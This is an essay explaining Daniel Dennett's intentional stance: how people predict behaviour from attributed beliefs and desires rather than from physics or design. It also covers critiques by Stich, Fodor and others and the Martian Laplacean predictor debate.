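# The Intentional Stance: Predicting People from Beliefs and Goals Rather Than from Physics

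## Three ways to predict what something will do

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, with beliefs and desires, and working out what such an agent would do next. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named the method, but everyone uses it. Suppose a woman phones home to say she will be back within the hour, and her husband asks her to pick up a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears the call can predict that within an hour or so a car will stop outside the house and she will get out with a bottle of wine. She might forget, or the car might break down, but most people would still expect her to arrive with the wine.

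The eavesdropper can predict that the bottle will arrive without knowing anything about the woman's muscles, the car's engine, the traffic or the shop she will choose, even though all of these have to go a certain way for it to arrive. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) uses a similar phone call in a thought experiment that compares an ordinary human predictor with a Martian who knows only physics. To explain the human's success, he distinguishes three methods of prediction, which he calls the physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance. They differ in what the predictor must know beforehand, what kind of prediction they give, and what can make that prediction wrong.

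### The physical stance

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a system will do from its physical make-up, the forces on it and the laws of physics. Everyday knowledge of physics can be enough. A cook who knows what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner is taking the physical stance, and so is anyone who expects a branch heavy with snow to snap. The prediction describes physical events, in as much detail as the information behind it allows.

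Predicting from physics had a famous early success in astronomy. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), Laplace describes how Edmond Halley recognised that the comets seen in 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same one, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. The astronomer Alexis Clairaut then calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759. It did so within weeks of that date.

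Laplace thought the same regularity held everywhere. He wrote that the path of a single molecule of air is as certain as the orbit of a planet, and that only our ignorance makes the two look different. He imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and that could do the mathematics. For this being "nothing would be uncertain", in the future or the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon; a plainer name is the Laplacean predictor. It starts from knowledge of the world's microstate, meaning its complete physical state, particle by particle. It could predict people too, since Laplace held that even the freest will cannot act without a cause.

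He did not think humans could become such predictors. He wrote that astronomy gives a "feeble idea" of the imagined intelligence, but that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from it. His picture also combines determinism with predictability. Determinism means that, given how things are at one time, the laws of nature fix everything that happens afterwards. Predictability requires somebody able to work the future out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* points out that neither implies the other, and that no intelligence within a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future.

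Even the starting data would be hard to get. The same entry gives the example of a woman, Mary, who steps outside at night, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay out a little longer. A month earlier, the light she noticed had not yet reached the solar system. To predict Mary's evening a month ahead, a physicist would therefore need to know the state of everything around her, out to the distance light travels in a month.

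Dennett calls it a dogma of the physical sciences that the physical stance always works in principle, setting aside quantum randomness as a minor complication. In practice, it fails when there are too many variables to measure or too much to calculate. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) gives the example of a computer that plays chess. Someone could predict its next move by tracing the electrical energy through the whole machine until it printed a reply, but this would be enormous and pointless work, because there are much easier ways to find out.

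### The design stance

An alarm clock shows one of the easier ways. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by glancing at the front, without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight, or whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. They assume that it is a working alarm clock and expect it to ring at the time shown on the alarm dial. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, treats this as the classic example and describes a traveller in a motel room who sets a clock they have never seen before and wakes to it the next morning.

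Someone taking the design stance predicts what a system will do by assuming that it does what its makers built it to do, or what evolution shaped it to do. Dennett applies the stance to hearts, kidneys and flowers as well as machines, and a gardener who expects heavy pruning to produce denser foliage is using it too. These predictions require knowing what the thing and its parts are for, and they hold only as long as it works properly.

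How much of the design a predictor needs to know depends on the question. The clock's face is enough to predict when the alarm will sound. Predicting how many minutes the clock will lose in a week may require looking at the gears, but not knowing what metal they are made of. An engineer reading a circuit diagram similarly assumes that each resistor and transistor will work as designed.

This shortcut works only for designed behaviour. If the clock is filled with liquid helium, in Dennett's example, nobody can predict what it will do from its purpose. The predictor has to use physics to work out how those particular materials behave at that temperature. Ordinary breakdowns also require physics. Someone who says "It won't work, it's full of flood water" is predicting from the physical stance, even though people normally understand the machine by its function.

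### The intentional stance

Some systems are too complicated to predict even from their design. By 1971, Dennett reported, even the designers of the best chess programs could no longer predict their moves by following the program. An opponent could still work out the machine's best move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expect the machine to make it.

In the general recipe Dennett gave ten years later, the predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation. The predictor then expects it to do whatever best serves those desires in light of those beliefs. Dennett has rules for choosing the beliefs and desires, and the predictions depend heavily on them. The method therefore predicts an action from information about the agent's goals and what it has had the chance to find out.

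In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party this evening, so he will presumably stay away. We can infer this without referring to Jay's brain. We can also predict what a friend will expect Jay to do if we know that the friend has heard all this and likes to keep track of Jay.

A "belief" here is a piece of information, true or false, that the agent has and can act on. A "desire" is a goal, whether or not the agent feels any longing. Having information means more than storing it. In one of Dennett's examples, a man owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English, so nobody could predict his behaviour from the information on his shelves. The word "intentional" goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who used a related term for the way thoughts are about something,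 as Jay's belief is about Sally. It does not mean "on purpose" here.

None of this requires deciding whether chess programs have minds. In 1971 Dennett said the prediction is the same whether one speaks of the computer's beliefs or its "information-store". He calls anything that people can predict in this way an intentional system, and by 1981 he required the predictions to be reliable and plentiful. By then he also argued that any such system is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. Many philosophers reject that last claim, but they can still use the method.

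The everyday practice of explaining and predicting people by what they think and want is called folk psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, revised 2021) lists "the intentional stance" as one of several other names for it, along with "commonsense psychology" and "belief-desire psychology". But folk psychology is something people do, and how they do it is a question for psychologists. The intentional stance is Dennett's account of a method, which he applies to animals and machines as well as people. For example, a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another will go for the cheese, and he doubts that anyone needs to have studied mice in mazes to predict this.

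The intentional stance can fail in more ways than the other two because it assumes more. It assumes that the system works as designed, so a fault that would spoil a prediction from the design stance will spoil this one as well. It also assumes that the design is good and that the system will find the sensible thing to do. The predictor may also be wrong about what the agent knows or wants, or several options may be equally sensible. The agent may also be better than the predictor at finding the best move, which is the usual difficulty in predicting a strong chess opponent.

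When a prediction about a person fails, we rarely start by doubting that she is rational. We say that she must not have heard, didn't see the sign, or cares less about punctuality than we supposed. Dennett noticed this habit in 1971. It creates a problem, because a predictor who is free to revise the beliefs and desires after the event can explain away almost any mistake. The revisions are useful only if they improve the next prediction. Revision also doesn't settle every case. When people deceive themselves or seem to believe contradictory things, the method doesn't clearly determine what they believe. In extreme cases, others stop reasoning about what a person wants and rely on known patterns of response, which is closer to the design stance.

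The same object can call for all three stances. A person playing against Dennett's chess computer treats it as an agent, an engineer improving its program treats it as a designed system, and a repairman looking for a burnt-out part treats it as a physical object.

### The grain of a prediction

Predictions differ in grain, which is how finely they describe what will happen. For the woman on the phone, "She will buy wine" is a coarse prediction, and a list of the exact movements of her hand as she takes the bottle off the shelf is a fine one. We can make the first from the intentional stance, but not the second. She may use either hand, pay by card or in cash, and choose any of a hundred bottles, and she would still be buying wine.

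Dennett readily admits that the intentional stance cannot predict the exact trades a stock trader will make or the exact words of a politician's speech. But people can still use it to be very confident that this trader will not buy shares in utilities today, or that the politician will side with the unions against the party. Similarly, a typical chess position allows a great many moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit. A player who cannot tell which of these the opponent will choose can still rule out most of the legal moves.

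A coarse description sometimes predicts behaviour better than a detailed one. Dennett argues this against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who hoped to predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs or desires. In Dennett's thought experiment, a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. The bar is then moved slightly farther away, so that four steps no longer reach it. If the mouse had learned a sequence of bodily movements, it should take four steps and poke its nose into empty air. Someone who thinks the mouse wants food and believes that pressing the bar will bring it would expect a fifth step. A follower of Skinner could redescribe the training to allow for the extra step, for instance by saying that the mouse had learned to press the bar down by whatever movements it took. Dennett replies that people and animals act on how things seem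 to them. A man rewarded for always choosing the longer of two pictures will choose the wrong one when shown an optical illusion in which one line only looks longer.

Another advantage of coarse predictions is that they can be strung together. Because it does not matter how the woman buys the wine, a predictor can go straight on to what will happen once she is home, without first working out which shop she went to or where she parked. But coarseness can also be a way of cheating. Dennett remarks that astrologers' forecasts are often so vague that almost any event can seem to confirm them. A fair comparison between the stances must therefore first fix how detailed the predictions should be. The woman's husband can already predict well whether there will be wine with dinner, though only physics could predict where each of her fingers will be at six o'clock.

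### Where the idea came from

Dennett set out the three stances in the *Journal of Philosophy* in February 1971, with a chess computer as his main example. He gave a fuller statement, which also uses the term "intentional strategy", in a 1981 volume based on the Herbert Spencer Lectures at Oxford. That paper became a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the first full-scale presentation of a theory he had been working on for almost twenty years. Computer scientists took an interest early. John McCarthy, whose notes set the alarm clock example in a motel, was one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and when to describe a machine as having beliefs and goals has been a practical question in that field ever since.

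Dennett's distinction leaves three questions open. How can a method that ignores almost everything about a person's body predict what that person will do? If the laws of physics govern every particle in that body, why can't anyone, in practice, use them to calculate the same predictions? And would an AI that learned to predict the world also have to think in terms of agents?

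## Dennett's case for predicting by beliefs and desires

Dennett's method predicts what a person will do from her situation and ignores most of what goes on in her body. The predictions are based on what she has had the chance to learn and what someone in her position would want, and *True Believers* gives rules for working out both.

Maria takes the train home from work and has to collect her daughter from nursery by half past six. At four o'clock the office manager emails everyone to say that a fallen tree has closed the railway line until morning. A bus that stops outside the office would get Maria to the nursery at a quarter past six. Where will she be at half past five, when she normally leaves for the station?

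### Attributing beliefs

The predictor first decides to treat Maria as a rational agent, then attributes to her the beliefs she ought to have, meaning those a sensible agent would have picked up in her place. Dennett points out that people normally know about the things they have seen and heard, and that we are slow to accept exceptions. If a man was wide awake and watched someone load a gun, few people would believe him if he said he didn't know it was loaded.

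Still, nobody takes in everything. Dennett remarks that he doesn't usually know the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers in a room, although he could easily count them. So his rule is to attribute to an agent all the truths that are relevant to her interests and that her experience has made available. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of a pub where a group is discussing AI while a football match plays on the television. Someone who cares about only one of these will probably leave knowing more about that one. By the same rule, Maria knows that the line is closed, when the nursery shuts and where the bus stops, since she has walked past the stop for years. She probably doesn't know how many words the email contained.

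This rule attributes slightly too much, because people forget even important things. It also leaves out false beliefs, which Dennett explains mostly by true ones. A man may believe something false because he correctly believes that Jones told him so, that Jones is clever and that Jones wasn't trying to deceive him. Another man wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool, but he is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it. If a reliable colleague had told Maria that workers had already cleared the tree, the predictor could attribute to her the false belief that the trains were running. To attribute more sophisticated beliefs, true or false, the predictor must trace the reasoning that led to them.

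One consequence is that most of what anyone believes must be true. Dennett guesses that his rule would cover over nine tenths of a person's beliefs, though he doubts anyone could agree on how to count them. The estimate seems plausible because most beliefs are mundane. Dennett says that even if every claim in Democritus's physics was false, Democritus still knew which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals.

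### Attributing desires

The rule for desires is similar. The predictor attributes the desires the agent ought to have. For people, Dennett starts with survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the avoidance of pain. Mentioning one of these usually ends a series of "why?" questions. The predictor then adds desires for whatever the agent believes is good for her, and for whatever she believes is the best means to something else she wants. Maria wants her daughter to be safe, so she wants to reach the nursery on time, and so she wants a way to get there. Bizarre or self-destructive desires need a special explanation, as false beliefs do.

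Speech lets the predictor be far more specific. Dennett imagines someone asking for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Nobody could have predicted that order from the customer's need for food. Speech can also make a desire more exact. We often have to ask for what we want, and asking forces us to settle details we didn't care about. Dennett illustrates this with a waiter who takes an order for baked beans and asks how many. Once people have named something, they also want to get exactly that, because they want to keep their word. If Maria tells a colleague that she is taking the number 12 bus, the predictor knows which bus to expect, and she now has a small extra reason to take it.

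Dennett therefore warns against concluding that beliefs and desires are sentences stored in the head. We easily draw that conclusion because we are always putting them into words, but most of them may never have been as precise as those words.

### Making the prediction and correcting it

Dennett's predictor starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, so that she believes everything that follows from her beliefs and never believes a contradiction. The predictor then weakens this assumption where the evidence requires it. In practice, the predictor doesn't have to list every consequence of Maria's beliefs, and only needs her to see the ones that matter now. With the line closed, there is no train, and she will be late unless she finds another way. The bus is cheap and will get her there in time, while a taxi costs more and walking would take too long. The predictor therefore expects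 her to be at the bus stop at half past five.

Suppose a colleague instead sees her walking towards the station. Perhaps she was in a meeting all afternoon and never read the email. Or perhaps she read it, but is going to the station because taxis wait there, or because she forgot and set off out of habit.

All three accounts fit what the colleague has seen, but they lead to different predictions about the next few minutes. If Maria never read the email, the notice at the station will surprise her. If she wants a taxi, she will walk past the notice to the rank. The colleague can also test whether she never knew or forgot by calling after her that the trains aren't running. She will ask what happened if she hasn't heard, but is more likely to groan and turn round if she forgot.

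John McCarthy describes another kind of mistake in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), which he wrote before Dennett's paper was published. People sometimes pursue a subgoal so stubbornly that it defeats the main goal. Maria might be so used to catching the 5.40 that she waits on the platform for news of it while the last useful bus leaves. McCarthy argues that an observer can often predict such failures while still reasoning in terms of beliefs and goals, much as someone who knows a clock runs slow can predict when it will ring without opening it.

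### What the method can predict

Dennett thinks we underestimate the method because we use it without noticing. He asked his Oxford audience why it would be a bad idea to let each college create and award its own degrees whenever it liked. The full answer is long, but almost anyone can produce it without having seen a university try the policy, and most people would agree on the main points. It involves predicting how students, employers and rival colleges would respond to the new degrees, and then to each other's responses.

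In chess, ruling out most of the legal moves helps a predictor even when several good ones remain. If thirty moves are legal and six are worth considering, the chance of guessing correctly rises from one in thirty to about one in six. When a move is forced, meaning that one option is clearly best, the method can identify it. The predictor can also explain why a tempting move is unlikely. Dennett says a chess computer will leave a knight alone because it knows that taking the knight would eventually lead to losing a rook, and it doesn't want that.

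A stock trader's exact trades are even harder to predict, because many possible trades may look equally sensible to an observer, and the choice can depend on details the observer doesn't have.

Dennett's most ambitious example is predicting what would happen if the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Such an announcement would be unprecedented, yet much of what would follow is easy to predict. The President would confer with the Cabinet and suspend the Secretary while investigators looked into his politics and his sanity. Officials would announce this at a news conference, journalists would report it, editorial writers would comment, and readers would send letters about the editorials.

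A predictor can string these steps together, as with the woman and her wine, because the President's response depends on his believing that the Secretary has confessed, and hardly at all on whether he heard it from an aide or on television. Dennett says that at some points in social life, what people do depends on whether they believe or want a certain thing, and not on any of the countless other ways they differ.

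Each step in a chain of predictions adds uncertainty. If ten independent steps each had a 95 per cent chance, all ten would happen only about 60 per cent of the time. The Secretary's case is more secure because many routes lead to the same result. If no one held a news conference, the story would still get out. Dennett himself calls these predictions "not terribly interesting". They don't cover whether the confession was true or how Moscow would react. They are valuable because an ordinary newspaper reader could make dozens of them in a few minutes about something that has never happened.

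### The lectern and the thermostat

If anything we can successfully predict from beliefs and desires is an intentional system, then everything may be one. Dennett raised this problem himself, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking as an example. If we treat the lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put.

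Dennett replies that the beliefs and desires don't help us predict what the lectern will do. We already knew that it would stay still, and we chose a belief and a desire to fit. If we move the lectern into the corridor, its desire to be at the centre of the world ought to make it try to get back. When it doesn't, the predictor has to decide that it now thinks the corridor is the centre. Physics correctly predicts the lectern's behaviour in both places without any revision. By contrast, treating people, animals and chess computers as agents often gives us predictions that we have no other practical way of making.

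The philosopher Mark Richard later argued that this didn't solve the problem, and that a theory can't explain what a belief is unless it can also explain what isn't one. In reply, Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, put more weight on the number of predictions. He argued that one success counts for very little, whereas someone using the intentional stance on a person can produce as many new predictions as they like and find that the great majority do far better than chance. For the lectern, the stance produces only the prediction that it will do nothing.

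A thermostat is harder to exclude, and Dennett accepts it as a believer of a very limited kind. He says it turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. He is willing to give it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but he calls it as degenerate a case as anyone could want. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment, so its "beliefs" are about temperature only because of the equipment it is attached to.

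Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye to recognise people huddled together and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it that they are cold. With some knowledge of geography, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold when it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It can also choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use on a water tank without rebuilding it, and adds to the functions of its internal states. At some point nobody can imagine another job that the whole system would suit, and it becomes natural to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which this happens. People are so much further along the same scale that understanding a thermostat tells us very little about how a person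 works.

Other sympathetic readers disagreed about where the scale should begin. McCarthy compared counting the thermostat as intentional to including 1 or 2 in the number system. He thought the case was nearly trivial, but that leaving it out would make the theory worse. He added that an intentional description is often the best way to express what people know about their thermostat, even though the repairman knows more. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would restrict talk of beliefs to cases where it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. That seems a better test for explanation. The same small mechanism does the same thing whenever a simple thermostat acts, so describing it already unifies the episodes. But Maria may wait for a bus, telephone the nursery or ask a neighbour for help, and her desire for someone to collect her daughter connects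 these actions.

### Why it works

Predicting a thermostat's behavior from beliefs and desires works, in short, because engineers built it so that people could understand and use it in this way. Any competent engineer can also give a longer explanation of what is inside. For people, Dennett offers only the short explanation, that evolution has shaped human beings to believe what they ought to believe and want what they ought to want. He regards this as true but "strikingly uninformative", because it leaves out how the brain does it.

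Even the short answer is too strong. The philosopher Stephen Stich, whose criticisms Dennett took seriously, points out in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981, reprinted 2011) that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to treat every similar food as poisonous. If it has plenty of other things to eat, many false beliefs will do it little harm, and one true belief may save its life. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, add that an animal's having evolved doesn't show that evolution selected each of its traits. Sheep evolved and are stupid, but it doesn't follow that nature selected them for stupidity. Evolution gives some reason to expect people to be sensible about things that mattered to their ancestors' survival, but it can't guarantee that the method will work. The evidence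 that it does work comes from using it.

Dennett wrote in 1981 that "we just do not know" how the brain produces behavior that can be predicted from beliefs and desires. A follower of Skinner would say that "she wants ice cream" is shorthand for a long history of rewards for eating ice cream. Dennett objects that even if that were true, we would learn very little from it about the machinery inside her. A more popular theory held that the brain contains a language of thought, in which each belief is a physical structure with parts corresponding roughly to the words of a sentence.

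Dennett thought some version of this theory would turn out to be right. When engineers make a system slightly more capable, for example by having it recognise ten per cent more words, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. Brains somehow avoid this, since they are finite but can keep learning almost without limit. Human language is the only known system of representation with that kind of flexibility, so perhaps the brain uses something similar. Dennett summarised the argument as "what else could it be?", and noted that every version of the theory proposed so far ran into the same explosion of complexity.

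### Mild realism

Dennett's main claim does not depend on the theory of a language of thought. He distinguishes the pattern in what people do, which we use to predict them from their beliefs and desires, from a matching arrangement that may exist inside the brain. He considers the first "confirmed beyond skepticism" and the second an open question.

This puts him between two familiar views of belief. On one view, Maria's belief that the line is closed is like a virus, a fact inside her that observers can only guess at until somebody looks. On the other, it is more like having style, which depends on who is judging. Dennett holds that beliefs are objective, but that one can detect them only by using the predictive strategy and checking whether it succeeds. Maria believes that the line is closed if the interpretation that best predicts her behaviour includes that belief. This is an objective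 matter because observers can choose whether to use the strategy, but not how well it would work.

He calls this a milder sort of realism because it leaves some questions without answers. A man in a bar once phoned a biologist Dennett knew and asked, to settle a bet, whether rabbits were birds. When the biologist said no, the man swore and hung up. A strong realist would say that the man either did or didn't really believe that rabbits were birds, whatever the evidence. Dennett thinks that in cases of confusion or self-deception there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs a person has. He also thinks that two interpretations may sometimes predict equally well, though whether they do is a matter of fact.

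More than one set of beliefs and desires could fit the same behavior, but Dennett expects this to cause little trouble in practice when we interpret people. He credits McCarthy with an analogy from cryptography. A short coded message may have two completely different solutions, but the longer the message, the less likely this becomes. A thermostat does so few things that many interpretations would fit, whereas a person provides an enormous amount of behavior to interpret.

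Stich finds the position unstable. Dennett had conceded that discovering some "people" were organic puppets under remote control would upset our view of them as believers. But the puppets would be just as predictable as before, so on Dennett's theory the discovery should make no difference. If it does, Stich argues, then our ordinary idea of belief includes something about what goes on inside the believer. This is a serious objection to Dennett's theory of what beliefs are, but it is less of a problem for his account of prediction, since someone can use the method to predict whether Maria will catch the bus without settling what beliefs are.

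### When people are irrational

Stich's other objection is to the method itself. People make mistakes constantly, and we easily describe those mistakes in terms of beliefs and desires. He gives the example of an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. The astronaut may have miscalculated, or perhaps he could see a nearby asteroid but forgot to allow for its gravity. Both explanations are ordinary, but neither applies to an ideally rational agent, who would never make such mistakes. Stich adds that psychologists had by then published many studies of predictable errors in human reasoning, and that their findings would make no sense if having beliefs required perfect rationality.

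Stich also rejects Dennett's account of what we do when a prediction fails. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich's first guess is that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. Stich agrees that we look for hidden beliefs and motives when we can't imagine making the mistake ourselves. If a worker has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building when a red light flashes, sees the light and does nothing, we won't accept that evacuating didn't occur to him. But this suggests to Stich that we compare other people with ourselves, not with an ideal.

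Dennett (1981) replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, printed immediately after Stich's paper in the same journal, that he had never meant "rational" to require believing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. He used the word as a general term of approval for good thinking, without tying it to a fixed set of logical rules. He then took up the lemonade stand example. If we point out the boy's mistake, we expect him to be surprised, because we assume he thought the change was right, to blush, because we assume he doesn't want to be seen to cheat, and to hand over the two cents. We still make these predictions by treating him as a mostly sensible agent, but Dennett thinks we can't say exactly what he believed when he made the mistake.

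In another paper from the same year, which Stich quotes, Dennett also accepted that people learn a great deal about each other from experience and use this knowledge to correct their predictions. He insisted only that it is "laid over" a framework of rationality. A chess player may say, "He'll forget about your knight once you move the queen." The speaker knows the opponent well enough to predict a lapse, but still assumes that the opponent will otherwise play to win.

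The method does not require people to be perfectly rational, and Fodor and Lepore doubt that it requires rationality at all. Some chess players reliably fall for a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, and an opponent can exploit the weakness without knowing what is wrong with their planning. Almost everyone sees the moon as larger near the horizon, and we can predict that they will without knowing whether any reasoning is involved. A customer can expect tomorrow's paper without working out the newsboy's motives, just by knowing that he intends to deliver it and that people generally do what they intend. On this view, prediction depends on reliable connections between states of mind and behaviour, whether or not those connections are rational.

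Dennett's later answer to Richard also applies here. If we predict people from thousands of separate psychological laws, we need to explain where we learned them. Nobody taught us one about Secretaries of State who confess to spying. It seems that we can predict behaviour in new situations because we assume people will act sensibly. Fodor and Lepore's examples all involve behaviour that someone has already seen many times.

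Stich is still right that Dennett tells the predictor to start from perfect rationality and revise downward without giving a rule for how far to go or in which direction. That information has to come from knowing people, or from experiments on how they choose, which have found errors regular enough to forecast. A stranger who knew about the email, the nursery and the bus could use Dennett's rules to predict that Maria would go to the bus stop, but only someone who had worked with her for years could add that she walks to the station without thinking when she is tired.

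## The case that physics could do without beliefs

Perhaps people predict one another from beliefs and desires only because they can't do the physics. The philosopher Robert Nozick put this objection to Dennett as a story, which Dennett retells in *True Believers*. Martians arrive who understand us as easily as a clever engineer understands a thermostat. As Laplacean predictors, they see Wall Street as swarms of subatomic particles rather than brokers, buildings and bids. They can work out days in advance which ink marks will appear on the paper tape that records the closing Dow Jones average, without ever having to treat anyone as believing or wanting anything.

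Dennett did not count the lectern as a believer because treating it as an agent gives us no predictions we didn't already have. Treating us as agents would give the Martians no new predictions either. We would then be believers to each other but not to them, so whether we have beliefs would depend on who was predicting our behavior.

No real being could do so much computing, but the objection requires only that a predictor with enough physical knowledge would lack nothing. If physical causes fix every movement Maria makes on her way to the bus stop, her beliefs add nothing for someone who has taken all those causes into account.

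Physics would also cover cases where beliefs are no help. Maria may faint on the way, and the Martians would forecast that as well as the walk, but reasoning about what she wants wouldn't reveal it. Jerry Fodor, one of the firmest defenders of belief among philosophers, accepts in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that generalisations about beliefs and desires have exceptions, and that explaining them may take neurology or biochemistry. He compares these generalisations to the geologists' rule that a meandering river erodes its outside bank, other things being equal. Geologists can't list in geological terms everything that might prevent the erosion, such as somebody building a dam.

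A complete physical description also seems to contain the everyday one. Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, imagines texting someone's whereabouts to a friend. A message giving the position and velocity of every particle in the person's body would be impractically long, but the friend could in principle work out from it who the person was and what room they were in, whereas nobody could work out the particles' positions and velocities from "she's sitting in the kitchen".

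### The order for 500 shares

Dennett replies that the Martians could predict everything and still miss something objective. Suppose a stockbroker decides to order 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. But the effect on the market would have been much the same if he had used his other hand or different words, or if a colleague had made the call. If the Martians don't see this, Dennett says, they have missed a real pattern in what they are observing. He compares them to someone who has studied one spark plug in great detail without realising that quite different devices would work in the same socket.

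This shows that the Martians have left out a generalisation, but not that they have failed to predict anything, since all their forecasts about the fingers, the voice and the ink came true. They don't know what the market would have done if the broker had placed the same order in another way.

They could try to find out by calculation, rerunning the morning with the broker dialling left-handed, then with a colleague dialling, and checking whether the tape came out the same. This would give them a long list of movements that all had the same effect. To extend the list without more calculation, they would have to know what its members had in common. Physics would be little help with that, because a phone call and a handwritten note may share no shape or sound.

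Fodor makes a similar point about speech. He says that no acoustic property is common to all utterances of the same word, so even "he said he would come" describes an event for which physics has no category. As evidence, he notes that engineers could not yet build a typewriter that took dictation. Phones now do this routinely, so a machine can evidently learn to sort sounds into words. But engineers have usually trained such machines on recordings that people had transcribed, so the machines learned their categories from people.

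Nozick's side has a good answer, which is that the Martians never need to extend their list because they can always calculate the next case. One can therefore accept that the pattern exists and still deny that a predictor with unlimited computing power would need it.

Leaving out beliefs begins to matter when somebody asks the Martians a question in our terms. If a broker wants to know whether anyone will order 500 shares tomorrow, the Martians have all the data they need, because they know where every particle will be. But they can't find the answer in it unless they also know which arrangements of particles count as an order. A trainee practising the words of an order on a dead line hasn't placed one, and neither has an actor in a film about Wall Street. A real order differs from these largely in what the speaker means to do and what the listener takes him to mean.

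### The contest over a bottle of wine

Dennett's next example avoids this difficulty because he words the prediction so that a physicist could make it too. A Martian and an Earthling listen as Mrs Gardner takes a phone call. The caller is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and Mrs Gardner asks the caller to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a large metallic vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive within an hour, and that two human beings will get out, one of them holding a paper bag with a bottle of alcoholic fluid in it.

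The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after tracing an extraordinary number of physical interactions. It has to calculate, for example, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles from the house and so avoid hitting another vehicle. The Earthling knows nothing about the intersection, so his success looks like magic to the Martian, which can't see how he knew that the person who got out at the shop would get back in the car.

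Dennett compares this to an old story about a servant in Baghdad who meets Death in the market and flees to Samarra, where Death already had an appointment with him that night. Fatalists think some events will happen whatever anyone does to avoid them. Dennett says they are wrong, but "almost right", because many human plans survive disturbances. For example, if the first shop has no wine, the driver will probably try another.

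Since both competitors make the same prediction, the contest can't show that physics fails to predict. The Martian's forecast is the safer one. If the other vehicle had been on course to hit the car, the Martian would have foreseen the crash, while the Earthling would still have expected the wine to arrive. But the Earthling did nearly as well with a few overheard sentences. It is a fact about the world that those sentences were enough, and a Martian that only traced particles would not have discovered it.

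However, the fact that beliefs let us predict with less calculation doesn't by itself make them special. Anyone can predict that a marble dropped into a bowl will come to rest at the bottom, without calculating its path. A Martian that could only trace paths would find this mysterious too. A fair contest would let the Martian use the shortcuts physicists use. These would help it with the marble but not much with the wine, because Mrs Gardner could have made her request in French, with completely different sounds, and a driver who understood French would have gone to the same shop.

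When Dennett gave the lecture in Oxford, a member of the audience pointed out that the Martian could include the Earthling in its calculations. In the full version of the story, the Earthling is disguised as a Martian and speaks their language by modulating X-rays. The Martian could calculate exactly which X-rays he would emit, so his prediction wouldn't surprise it. Dennett agreed, but said that the prediction would appear in the Martian's results word by word, "as on a Ouija board", and that the Martian would still be baffled that a piece of machinery with so little information about the car could produce a true sentence about it.

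The objection is right about prediction, because the Martian can forecast everything in the contest, including the other contestant. Dennett's answer is about explanation. By tracing events backwards, the Martian could explain why the driver and the Earthling were connected, since Mrs Gardner's words had affected both. It would still have to explain why the Earthling's sentence was true, and why he could do equally well the next day with a call about a train and a birthday cake. The physical details of the two calls might have almost nothing in common, but in both, somebody asked for something and somebody else agreed to bring it.

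### Whether the Martians see themselves as agents

Dennett noticed a flaw in his own story. A Martian that enters a contest with an Earthling already treats him as someone who believes his prediction and wants to win. The Earthling's disguise is meant to fix this by letting the Martian take him for another Martian and go on treating human beings as particles. But the Martian still regards other Martians as agents. Dennett concludes that the Martians might fail to recognise us as intentional systems but couldn't lack the concept. He says that if they observe, theorise, predict and communicate, they view themselves as intentional systems. In a note, he allows that there might be "marvelous, nifty, invulnerable entities" that do none of these things, but he can't see why we would call them intelligent.

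This argument is about the predictor, so it can't show that physical prediction of human beings fails or even that it leaves anything out. A Martian could treat its colleagues as agents when arguing with them and still study Wall Street in terms of particles.

Dennett also infers too quickly that anything that makes predictions must see itself as making them. A mechanical model of the solar system can forecast an eclipse without representing itself. His conclusion is more convincing for beings that bet against and learn from each other, because learning from a colleague requires judging what she knows. An AI that predicted the world in terms of quantum fields might do neither, and whether it would need the concept of an agent is a separate question.

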